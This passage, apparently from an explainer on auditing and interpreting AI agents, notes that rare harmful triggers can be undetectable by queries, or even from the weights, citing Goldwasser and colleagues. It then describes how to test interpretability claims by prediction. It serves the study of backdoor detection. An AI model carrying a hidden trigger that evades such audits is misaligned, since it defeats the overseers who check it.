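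| A rare trigger would cause serious harm | Open the network, but don't treat an unsuccessful search as proof of safety |

The warning in the last row applies even with full access to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some triggers are undetectable by queries, and also showed that for certain simple kinds of model, a trigger can be undetectable even to someone who has the weights.

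Some questions can be answered without internal access, including how often an agent fails under known conditions, which inputs change its action, what it holds steady, and whether people understand an explanation of it. The weights alone don't determine where a run ends, because that also depends on the environment.

An explainer who examines the network should choose the concepts and baselines before looking at the results, then use the finding to predict behaviour. For example, if a robot's network seems to store a planned route, editing that route should send the robot along a specific different path. If the robot only stumbles or stops, the edit has disrupted the network without showing that the route was stored there.
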